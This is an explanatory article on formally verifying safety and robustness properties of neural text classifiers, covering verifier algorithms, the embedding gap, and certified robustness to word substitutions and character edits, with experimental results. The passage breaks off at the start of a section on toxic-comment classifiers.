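# Formal verification of safety properties in text classifiers

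## What it means to prove something about a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into good and bad, flag abusive comments, or decide whether a message to a chatbot asks for medical advice. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples. Developers usually test them by counting their mistakes on labelled messages that were not used in training. Formal verification is stricter because it aims to prove mathematically that the classifier gives the right class for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has ever typed.

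Engineers have long applied formal verification to hardware, software and network protocols, but its use on neural networks is much more recent. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2019) traces the first method to a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski, which handled only networks with a single hidden layer. Verifying non-trivial networks became feasible around 2017. Most of the early work dealt with images and aircraft controllers.

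The usual argument for the extra effort is the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark, quoted by Bunel and colleagues, that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. It allows each pixel in an image of a handwritten eight to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong automated attack, with 200 search steps and ten random restarts, failed to make the network misread the digit, but an exhaustive search found an altered eight within the same limits that the network read as a two.

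Text classifiers are hard to test because people can say the same thing in many ways. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" People tend to overestimate chatbots' expertise, so a developer may want the system to recognise every such question and hold back from answering, but no test set contains every phrasing.

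### An embedding and a network

Neural networks compute with numbers, so a text classifier has two parts. The embedding, E, turns the text into a vector, a list of m numbers. The network, N, takes that vector and returns a score for each class, so the scores are N(E(text)). The classifier picks the class with the highest score.

Designers draw the line between E and N in different places. In many systems, E is a lookup table, such as GloVe, with one vector for each word, and N reads the word vectors of the whole message. In others, E is a large neural network, such as Sentence-BERT, that turns a sentence into a single vector, and N is a small classifier on top of it. A verifier, meaning a program that tries to prove a property or find an input that breaks it, normally works on N, so its theorems are about vectors. Whether they also hold for sentences depends on E, which the proof usually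 doesn't cover when E is a large network.

### Why "safe" is not a specification

A specification is the precise statement that the verifier has to prove: a set of inputs, and the output required for all of them. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, and the claim is then

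for all x: if P(x), then Q(N(x)).

For the painkiller question, P might be the condition that x lies within a certain distance of the question's vector, and Q the condition that "medical" scores higher than "not medical".

Nobody can formally state the P we would like to use, such as "x is a request for medical advice" or "x is harmful". *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates the problem with an image classifier that should recognise dogs as dogs. Formally stating which pixel arrays show a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Similarly, a formal definition of a harmful message that was good enough to verify against would already be a better classifier than the one being tested.

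So researchers prove narrower properties. Robustness requires that small changes to an input not change its class. Fairness, as Bollig formulates it, requires that two inputs get the same class if they differ only in sensitive features, such as gender or ethnicity. Equivalence requires that two networks agree on every input in a set. A developer could then safely replace a large network with a small one for inputs in that set.

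Safety rules are easier to specify when each input number has a definite meaning. The standard early benchmark for verifiers is a family of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Engineers could therefore write real safety rules, for instance that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is straight ahead and closing. The coordinates of a sentence embedding lack such definite meanings. No one can write a rule covering all sentences that mention a drug, because no agreed coordinate stands for "mentions a drug".

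The property most often verified for text classifiers is robustness around known examples. A person labels a message, and the proof shows that the classifier gives the same label to every version of the message within a set of allowed changes. The specification has to include the correct label, because a classifier that calls every message harmless never changes its answer and would otherwise count as perfectly robust. Results are therefore commonly reported as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves it will still classify correctly under every allowed change.

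Ideally, a specification would cover every input the network will receive in use, but as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, in most cases no precise mathematical definition of that set exists. The common substitute is a union of small regions around the training examples. These regions exclude messages far from every example, so a classifier could pass verification in every region and still misjudge a request unlike anything in the data.

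### What a verifier returns

Given a specification, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the precondition but for which the network gives the wrong output. It helps to reduce the output to one number first. With two classes, let y be the score of the right class minus the score of the other. The property is then "y is above 0", and a counterexample is any allowed input with y at or below 0. Bunel and colleagues show that adding a few layers to the end of the network also reduces more complicated conditions to a single number, including those that involve several classes and combine requirements with "and" and "or".

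Many verifiers are built on solvers, general programs that decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. The constraints describe a counterexample to the property. If the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), no counterexample exists and the property is proved. If it returns "sat", a counterexample exists and the property is false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule for the field's annual contest. In Casadio and colleagues' account of verifiers, "true" likewise means that an offending input exists. This convention confuses newcomers because the negative-sounding results, "unsat" and "false", mean that the property holds.

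*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verification algorithm sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A sound but incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". That answer is not evidence against the classifier, because the property may be true and the method too coarse to prove it.

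Completeness is possible in principle for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the most common non-linear step in a network. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Bollig proves that verifying ReLU networks is decidable for any property expressible in linear arithmetic, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether the property holds. However, for the kind of property at issue here, finding a counterexample is NP-complete and proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and every known algorithm for either problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

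### Four methods on one small network

The main families of algorithm differ in how they trade precision against speed, and a network small enough to check by hand shows the differences. It has two inputs, x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = h₂ − h₁ + 0.5

The property to prove is that y is above 0 for every allowed input.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3. Neither range includes negative numbers, so the ReLUs change nothing, and h₁ and h₂ have the same limits. The smallest y that these limits allow is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the largest is 3 − 0 + 0.5 = 3.5. The interval [−0.5, 3.5] contains both negative and positive numbers, so the method cannot determine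 the sign of y.

The calculation reaches −0.5 by combining the lowest value of h₂, which requires x₁ = 1, with the highest value of h₁, which requires x₁ = 2, but no input can satisfy both. Intervals record the range of each value but not how the values depend on each other, and this loss of information compounds with every layer. According to Casadio and colleagues, the method cannot certify anything useful on networks deeper than about ten layers.

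The interval calculation takes little compute, roughly as much as two ordinary runs of the network. Gowal and colleagues therefore put it inside the training loop, so that the network learned weights that give tight intervals. This is one form of robust training, which penalises errors on the worst inputs within a region around each example. On handwritten digits, with pixel shifts of up to 0.1, this method cut the share of test images whose label was wrong or unproved from 3.67% to 2.23%. On small colour photographs, that share fell from 78% but was still about 68%.

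Linear relaxation keeps the connections that intervals lose. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. It traps each non-linear unit between two straight lines and then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit by the appropriate line, until it has bounded y by linear functions of the inputs alone. When the limits already fix the sign of a ReLU's input, the two lines coincide and nothing is lost. Both ReLUs in the example are of this kind, so

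y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 2x₂ + 0.5.

The x₁ terms cancel, and since x₂ lies between 0 and 1, y lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The property holds.

Linear relaxation loses precision when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. Suppose the input ranges from −2 to 2. The tightest straight line above the ReLU rises from 0 at the left end to 2 at the right. At an input of 0, the line gives 1, while the ReLU gives 0. Such errors accumulate, so linear relaxation is incomplete too, though it is usually much tighter than intervals. It also scales well enough that Zhang and colleagues computed a guarantee for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The guarantee is a distance within which the class provably cannot change, though the true safe distance may be larger.

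Branch and bound handles loose bounds by splitting the input set. The verifier computes a lower bound on y over the whole set and stops if it is above 0. Otherwise, it splits the set and bounds y on each part, discarding the parts it has proved and splitting the rest until none remain or it finds a counterexample. In the example, splitting makes even crude interval bounds sufficient. Halving the range of x₁ raises the lower bound on y from −0.5 to exactly 0 on each half, which is still not above 0. Dividing the range into quarters raises the bound to 0.25 on every quarter, which completes the proof.

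A verifier can also split on a ReLU instead of an input, treating on and off as separate cases. This helps with a toy network from Bunel and colleagues that outputs −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −2 and 2. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Intervals give a lower limit of −8. But the two ReLUs are never on together, because the input to one is the negative of the input to the other. Splitting on either ReLU raises the lower limit to −4 in both cases, which proves the property.

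*Fast and Complete* (2020) combined such splits with quick linear bounds computed in parallel, and α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is based on the same combination. Splitting can make an incomplete method complete if an exact method settles the final pieces. But each ReLU whose sign is undecided can double the number of pieces, and splitting the input instead doesn't avoid this growth when the input has hundreds of coordinates.

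Satisfiability solving encodes the network's weights and ReLUs, the range of each input, and the negation of the property (here y ≤ 0) as constraints, and a solver checks whether any input satisfies them all. For the small network, the constraints reduce to 2x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0, which requires x₂ ≤ −0.25, but the specification requires x₂ ≥ 0. No input satisfies both, so the solver returns "unsat", which proves the property. If the constant in the network were −0.5 instead of +0.5, the solver would return "sat", with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, since y would be −0.5.

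*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for networks of some size. A naive solver tries both states of every ReLU, which can mean solving 2ⁿ separate problems for n ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It lets the candidate solution temporarily violate some of the ReLU conditions, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when repair fails. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which the naive count would exceed 10⁹⁰. Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex can still take several hours to find the exact safe distance around a single input on a network of that size.

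The later cases also use zonotopes, which are tighter shapes than boxes, and randomised smoothing, which derives a probabilistic guarantee from the model's predictions on many altered copies of a text.

Even a sound algorithm can give a wrong result on a real machine, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while deployed networks round at every step. The rounding also depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who built a search for inputs that break certified networks through rounding alone. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that the solvers inside supposedly sound verifiers may contain shortcuts that break soundness. One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, as Marabou does. These failures usually require a hostile designer or an input very close to the boundary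 between classes.

### The embedding gap

An image classifier's input vector is the image itself. Changing every pixel slightly produces another image, so a proof about a region of vectors is a proof about a set of images. This isn't true of text, because most vectors correspond to no sentence, and no one can run E backwards to see which sentences a region contains. For example, there is a vector exactly halfway between those for "Can I take these with wine?" and "Can I take these with water?", but there is no sentence halfway between the two.

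The distance between vectors is also an unreliable measure of similarity in meaning. Developers train embeddings to place sentences with similar meanings close together, and this mostly works, but they have no exact definition of similar meaning to train against. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is meant to represent. The gap includes both vectors that correspond to no sentence and sentences whose vectors are in the wrong place.

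Text is an extreme case of a wider problem, in which a verifier has to prove a property for inputs that have no meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a program whose input is 0 for yes or 1 for no. Because "either 0 or 1" takes a verifier a lot of computation to handle, people commonly write "between 0 and 1" instead, and the verifier then has to prove the property for meaningless values such as 0.97.

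Every verdict therefore needs to be checked. A counterexample may be a vector that no message can produce, in which case N has a real flaw that no user will trigger. A proof may cover a region that contains only one sentence, the one the researcher started from. Worse, E may map a sentence of the opposite class into the region, and then the proof guarantees that the classifier gets that sentence wrong.

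Researchers have dealt with the gap in two ways. One is to accept vectors as the subject of the specification and choose a region of them. The usual choice is the ε-cube, the set of all vectors whose every coordinate lies within ε of the corresponding coordinate of a given sentence's vector v:

|xⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j.

An ε-cube is a special case of a hyper-rectangle, or box, whose width can differ in each direction. Boxes take little compute to build and every verifier accepts them, which largely explains their popularity. The weakness of an ε-cube is that ε is a length in a vector space people can't interpret, and no fact about language determines how large it should be. Casadio and colleagues tried to use some information about language by drawing the box around the vectors of a sentence and several rewordings of it. They call this shape a semantic subspace.

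The alternative is to write the specification in terms of text. The researcher lists the changes that an adversary or a careless typist may make, such as swapping a word for one of its listed synonyms, and the verifier must show that no combination of them alters the class. Anyone can understand a guarantee of this form. The number of possible inputs is finite but grows fast. A message in which ten words have five substitutes each has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million, so verifiers rarely check them one by one. They commonly enclose the vectors of all the permitted substitutes in a box and compute bounds on the classifier's output over the whole box. Because the box also contains vectors that match no permitted word, the verifier may fail to prove a true property, but it cannot prove a false one.

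The verifier cannot check that every change on the permitted list preserves the correct answer, so someone has to vouch for that. Even a small change can alter the answer. Casadio and colleagues mention a dataset in which the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, and replacing "good" with "best" can be enough to change which answer is correct.

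## Word substitutions and misspellings in reviews and news

In September 2019, two groups independently published the first certificates for neural text classifiers. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certified classifiers of film reviews and news stories against synonym substitutions and typing errors. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, certified classifiers of film reviews and sentence pairs against synonym substitutions. Both groups wrote their specifications as lists of permitted changes to the text and adapted interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues had used on images.

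### Why nobody can check every version

Jia and colleagues give each word in a text a list of permitted words, which includes the word itself. Their specification requires the classifier to correctly label every text formed by picking one word from each list. A 20-word text with five options per word has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion, which would take three years to classify at a million per second. Film reviews are usually longer. In IMDB, a standard collection of reviews labelled positive or negative, the median review has 10³¹ permitted versions, and one has 10²⁷¹.

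One possible shortcut is to give the same vector to all words that the lists connect, so that no substitution can affect the classifier's output. When Jia and colleagues tried this on a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one group contained 19,122 of them, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Although each list holds only close neighbours, a chain of close neighbours can connect words with opposite meanings.

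The lists of substitutes come from a "counter-fitted" vector space, which has been adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms farther apart. A word's substitutes are its eight nearest neighbours in that space, excluding any that are too far away. A language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, then removes substitutes that make the surrounding passage much less likely.

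Huang and colleagues took synonyms from a database of paraphrases and kept those with the same part of speech as the original word. To model typing errors, they replaced characters with adjacent ones on an American keyboard. They allowed at most δ changes per text, where δ is a small number. Even so, one sentence in their film-review data has 1,436,026 versions with up to three typing errors, and one news item has 260,282 with up to two.

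### From a list of words to a proof

A two-word review shows how the bounds avoid this counting. Suppose the review is "great plot", the lists allow "good" or "fine" for "great" and "story" for "plot", and the word vectors are

great (3, 1), good (2, 2), fine (1, 0), plot (1, 1), story (0, 2).

The classifier adds the vectors of the two words to get (s₁, s₂) and computes y = s₁ − 0.5s₂ + 1.5. It labels the review positive if y is above 0.

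The first step is to put a box around the options for each word, using the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. For "great" and its substitutes, the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. For "plot" and "story", the ranges are 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. Adding the boxes puts both s₁ and s₂ between 1 and 4. So y is at least 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, and all six versions of the review are classified as positive. Longer lists only add the work of finding the smallest and largest coordinates.

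The bound is loose, because the lowest score any version gets is 1.5. The calculation gave the first word the vector (1, 2), which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second of "good", but no word has that vector. If the classifier's constant were 0.5 instead of 1.5, all six versions would still be positive, but the lower bound would be −0.5 and the proof would fail.

In a real network the same calculation continues through every layer. Jia and colleagues worked out interval rules for two operations that the image networks had not needed. One is multiplication, where the smallest and largest possible products are always among the four products of the intervals' endpoints. The other is softmax, which turns scores into proportions. These rules let them bound the outputs of two kinds of network common in language processing, LSTMs, which read a text word by word while updating a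 memory, and networks with attention, which weigh words against each other.

Boxes work well when every word may change at once, but they are much too large when only δ words may change. For that case, Huang and colleagues used a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains a given set of points. For one change, the points are the original text and every version with a single substitution. For two changes, they doubled each point's distance from the original. A text with changes A and B is then inside the enlarged hull, because it lies midway between the doubled A and the doubled B. The same argument applies to any δ.

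They never have to construct the hull, because a linear function takes its extreme values at the corners of such a shape. They only need to run each corner through the first layer, record the smallest and largest results, and use ordinary intervals for the remaining layers. In the example, "great plot" scores 4.5 and each single substitution lowers the score by 1.5. Doubling that drop gives a lower bound of 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, which happens to be exact.

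### Training on the bounds

On networks trained in the ordinary way, these bounds prove almost nothing. Both groups therefore made the bounds part of the training. For each example, the training program computes the ordinary loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong or unsure, and also an upper limit on the loss over all permitted versions. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum,

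(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the worst loss,

where κ is between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues used 0.8 for the film reviews. They began with boxes shrunk to a single point and let them grow to full size, since starting with full-sized boxes cost their convolutional network about 5 points of certified accuracy. One round of this training took two to four times as long as an ordinary round.

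The word vectors need training too. Jia and colleagues started from GloVe vectors and added a layer that transforms each word's vector before the program draws the box. Training can then move synonyms so that a box fits tightly around them. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, certified accuracy on their development data was at most 52.2%, compared with 72.5% for the full method.

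### What the 2019 experiments found

Jia and colleagues tested on 1,000 IMDB reviews and on all 9,824 test pairs of SNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, they allowed changes only to the second sentence. They compared training on bounds with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four random rewordings of each training example. They attacked the classifiers with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined candidate texts to search for a mistake.

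The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of test examples the network still classified correctly after the attack, and the second is the certified accuracy.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Training on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
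| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each cell. For the convolutional network with augmentation, the range is 0.3% to 35.2%, which is too wide to be very informative. After training on bounds, the gap is less than one percentage point. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

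On SNLI, augmentation did nearly as well against the attack as training on bounds. The sentences there are short, so random samples cover a fair part of what an attacker can do, which isn't true for reviews of several hundred words. When the attack succeeded against the network trained on bounds, it had usually changed only a couple of words, and the network's confidence in its original answer had mostly been low. The ordinary network was often easy to fool even when its confidence was high. In one case, its classification of a review changed when "discovered" replaced "found" in "I've finally found a movie worse than".

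Jia and colleagues deleted all words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from the reviews before classifying them, which limits how far these figures apply to real reviews. The lists cover only words in the vocabulary, so without the deletion a network could have earned a high certified accuracy by relying on words the attacker could not change.

Huang and colleagues used a shallow convolutional network on SST, which contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News, which contains short news items on four topics. They allowed up to three changes in SST and two in AG News. There were just few enough permitted versions that they could check the results by running every one. Here each cell gives, in order, ordinary accuracy, accuracy under an attack called HotFlip, and accuracy over all permitted versions.

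| Data and changes | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Training on attacked examples | Training on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typing errors | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
| SST, synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| AG News, typing errors | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

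The results in the column for training on attacked examples are the best argument for verification in either paper. A developer who trained on HotFlip's examples and then tested with HotFlip would have reported 74.9% accuracy under typing errors in SST, when the true figure was 25.8%. HotFlip had missed, for instance, that the misspelling in "you've sern them a million times" changes the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

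The case for training on bounds is weaker for synonyms. This method gained 1.9 points over training on attacked examples but lost 3.3 points of ordinary accuracy. The synonym lists were short, allowing at most 5,136 versions of any sentence, and an attack that takes little compute finds most of the versions that fool the classifier in a set that small.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Training on bounds lowered the accuracy of all these networks on unaltered text. On IMDB, the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues fell from 89% to 81%, and on SNLI the network that sums word vectors fell from 83% to 79%. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the drops ranged from 1.9 points on AG News to 5.6 points on SST with typing errors.

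Part of the cause seems to be that the networks could not fit their training data. The IMDB network trained on bounds classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network achieved on unseen reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutions may add a lot of noise, and that tighter bounds or better optimisation might recover some of the loss. A loose bound penalises the network for vectors that no text produces, like (1, 2) in the example, and training the network to classify those vectors correctly too reduces its accuracy somewhat.

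Huang and colleagues replaced GloVe with counter-fitted word vectors, which place synonyms closer together. This raised the share of sentences that the bounds could certify by as much as 33.2 percentage points, even for an ordinarily trained network, though ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

### Distances, deletions and programmed edits

Some researchers measured how far a text's vectors can move before the class changes, instead of using the lists. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, define the maximal safe radius as the largest distance ε such that moving the vectors of the chosen words by up to ε never changes the class. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they compute bounds. Linear relaxation gives a lower bound, within which the class is guaranteed not to change, and a tree search for real words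 that change the class gives an upper bound.

With very small embeddings, the safe radius for some words in IMDB reviews exceeded the width of the whole embedding space, which proves that no replacement for that one word can change the verdict. On SST, the average guaranteed radius for a single word fell from 0.278 of the space's width with five-dimensional vectors to 0.002 with a hundred dimensions. The small vectors were trained on the classification task itself and encoded little beyond whether a word is positive or negative. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the region inside the radius also contains meaningless texts, so the embedding gap remains.

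Robustness to substitutions concerns classifiers that react too much to small changes. In 2020 Welbl and colleagues studied the opposite fault, under-sensitivity, in which a classifier keeps its answer, or becomes more confident in it, after most of the text is deleted. Their specification requires that deleting words never make the classifier more confident. If a network becomes more confident that one sentence follows from another as words are deleted, it is probably relying on something other than the meaning of the sentences. According to Casadio and colleagues, Welbl's group ran its tests on SNLI and a similar dataset and again used interval bounds for the proofs.

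Other methods let the user specify which edits are permitted, such as doubling a word or dropping a minor one, and how often each may occur. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) covers some edits with extra training examples and others with bounds. ARC, published in 2021 by Yuhao Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the makers of CROWN), extended such certificates to LSTMs. It handles only a few edits at a time, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud note in *S-GBT* (2026) that it becomes less effective as the number of permitted substitutions rises.

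### Certifying a number of character edits

People who mistype also leave characters out and put extra ones in. The Levenshtein distance, which counts all these errors, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Intervals are poorly suited to this distance because one inserted character shifts everything after it and changes the length of the input. Replacements are also a problem if any character may replace any other, because the box at each position must then hold the whole alphabet, and the combined box contains every text of that length.

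Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, solved this with a method called LipsLev, which bounds how much one edit can matter. Let g be the margin, the score of the right class minus the score of a rival. Suppose some number G satisfies

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × (Levenshtein distance between S and S′)

for all texts S and S′. G is then a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the function can change. A text with margin g keeps its class for at least g/G edits, rounded down. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, two edits can lower it to 0.7 at worst, so the class is safe. The classifier has to run only once, on the original text.

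The hard part is finding G. The Levenshtein distance is defined for characters, but inside the network a text is a sequence of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore measure distances there with an extension, the ERP distance, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing one vector by another costs the distance between them. They then find a limit for each layer:

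- In the embedding, one edit costs at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- A convolutional layer slides a window over the sequence, so each vector enters several windows, once at each place in the window. Adding up the sizes of the weight matrices for those places gives the layer's limit.
- The ReLUs never increase a distance.
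- The last layer adds up the vectors and scores the classes, and its limit is the size of the difference between the weights for the two classes.

G is the product of these limits. In ordinarily trained networks, it was as high as 2,850 in tests on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, and the method certified nothing. The remedy is to divide each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at or below 1.

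The LipsLev experiments used networks with one convolutional layer, trained on four datasets with three ways of measuring vector length. For each dataset, the table shows the measure that gave LipsLev its highest certified accuracy at one edit. Checking every one-edit version of each text gives the exact robust accuracy, which no certified accuracy can exceed.

| Data | Ordinary accuracy | All versions, 1 edit | Intervals, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
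|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 |

For one AG News item, LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second, while checking every altered version took 29 seconds. Intervals were no faster than checking every version in this comparison, because they need a separate run through the first layers for each of what can be 85,686 altered texts. Neither intervals nor checking every version is practical for two edits.

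The accuracy is poor. An ordinarily trained network of the same kind gets up to 89% on SST-2, about 20 points more than the certified one. A classifier that always gave the same label would have a certified accuracy of about 56% on the SST-2 validation data, while the best of the certified networks reached 10.7%. On AG News, which has four topics of equal size, such a classifier would have a certified accuracy of about 25%. LipsLev beats that at one edit but not at two. The results are good enough to be useful only on Fake-News, where the comparison covers just 50 texts. Longer texts are generally easier to certify because a single character matters less in them.

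The method does not yet extend to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers usually read text as tokens, chunks of several characters, and one typo can change how the text is split. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on this type of certificate, describes LipsLev as a first step in applying such certificates to language.

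### Deeper networks and longer texts

The 2019 methods did not scale to large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a transformer with about a hundred million weights, and found them too loose to use. It and later methods such as *CluCERT* (2025) and *AdaptDel* (2025) instead use certificates based on random sampling.

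Research on exact certificates has continued with smaller networks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how steeply the output can change with each input coordinate, and adds those limits to the training loss. Bouri and colleagues also limit the curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. If M holds the limits on the slopes and T those on the curvature, a change δ in the input lowers the output by at most

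Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

They report 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than with slopes alone. The improvement presumably comes from training, which produces smoother networks when it penalises curvature. The formula can't be the reason, because M already limits the slope everywhere in the region. The first sum is therefore a valid bound without the second, and adding the second only loosens it.

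The most recent advance concerns length. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, use synonym lists like those of 2019 and ask when interval bounds survive a text of any length. The answer depends on how the network updates its memory. In Mamba and similar models, each memory cell h changes by the rule

new h = a × old h + u,

where a is between 0 and 1 and neither a nor u depends on h. Old uncertainty therefore fades. If a is exactly 0.9 and u is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the uncertainty in h never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, however long the text is. In an LSTM the memory feeds back into its own update, and intervals can keep growing even where the real differences shrink. In the LSTMs and similar networks that Xie and Alanwar trained, the bounds became useless after a few dozen tokens.

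This leads to certificates that hold however many times a passage is repeated before a document, even if an attacker alters each copy differently. On one task, small minGRU networks kept nearly all their certificates under this condition, with more than 80% ordinary accuracy. Mamba did less well, falling below 78% in two of three training runs. The guarantee does not extend to arbitrary long texts, for which the bounds were mostly too loose.

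### Do the substitutes keep the meaning?

Nearly all of this work takes a word's substitutes from its neighbours in some vector space or from a database. If a substitute is missing, the proof doesn't cover every version of the text. If a substitute changes the correct label, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels some version. Casadio and colleagues give the example of "good" and "best" in SNLI. "She ordered a good wine" implies that she ordered a good drink, but not that she ordered the best drink.

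Jia and colleagues say only that they chose the lists so that an altered text is likely to be grammatical and keep its label. Their evidence comes from Alzantot and colleagues, whose lists they adapted and who had found that people gave altered texts the same label as the originals. In that earlier work, an attacker could replace the same word repeatedly and drift away from its original meaning, so Jia and colleagues required every substitute to be a neighbour of the original word.

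These replies are fairly convincing for film reviews. Some of the attack's substitutions are odd: "worst" became "toughest", "incredible" became "unthinkable", and "a creepy guy" became "a terrifying buddy". But a hostile review contains many hostile words, so a reader can still tell what the writer thought of the film.

They are less convincing for SNLI, where a single word can determine the answer. The human judges had seen texts produced by an attack, which are a tiny, unrepresentative sample of the texts the specification permits. Substitution lists built from counter-fitted vectors also contain obvious mistakes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) prints 30 such candidates for "on", including "dated", "days", "per" and the Spanish "sobre". Jia and colleagues use at most eight neighbours per word and filter them with a language model, which should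 remove many of these mistakes. However, they apply the filter only in testing, so the network learns to ignore the difference between a word and all its listed neighbours, including the bad ones.

Readers can recover the intended word from most typos that replace a letter with a neighbouring key, though "your" can still become "tour". The Levenshtein specification has no list of substitutions to filter, so it allows the one-character change from "not funny" to "now funny". A certificate for a single edit requires the classifier to give both phrases the same label.

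## Toxic comments, recurrent networks and transformers

Film reviews and news stories are convenient test data, but misclassifying a film review harms nobody. Casadio and colleagues found only one earlier verification study of text classifiers that used a safety-relevant dataset. In that study, *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) certified classifiers that detect toxic comments.

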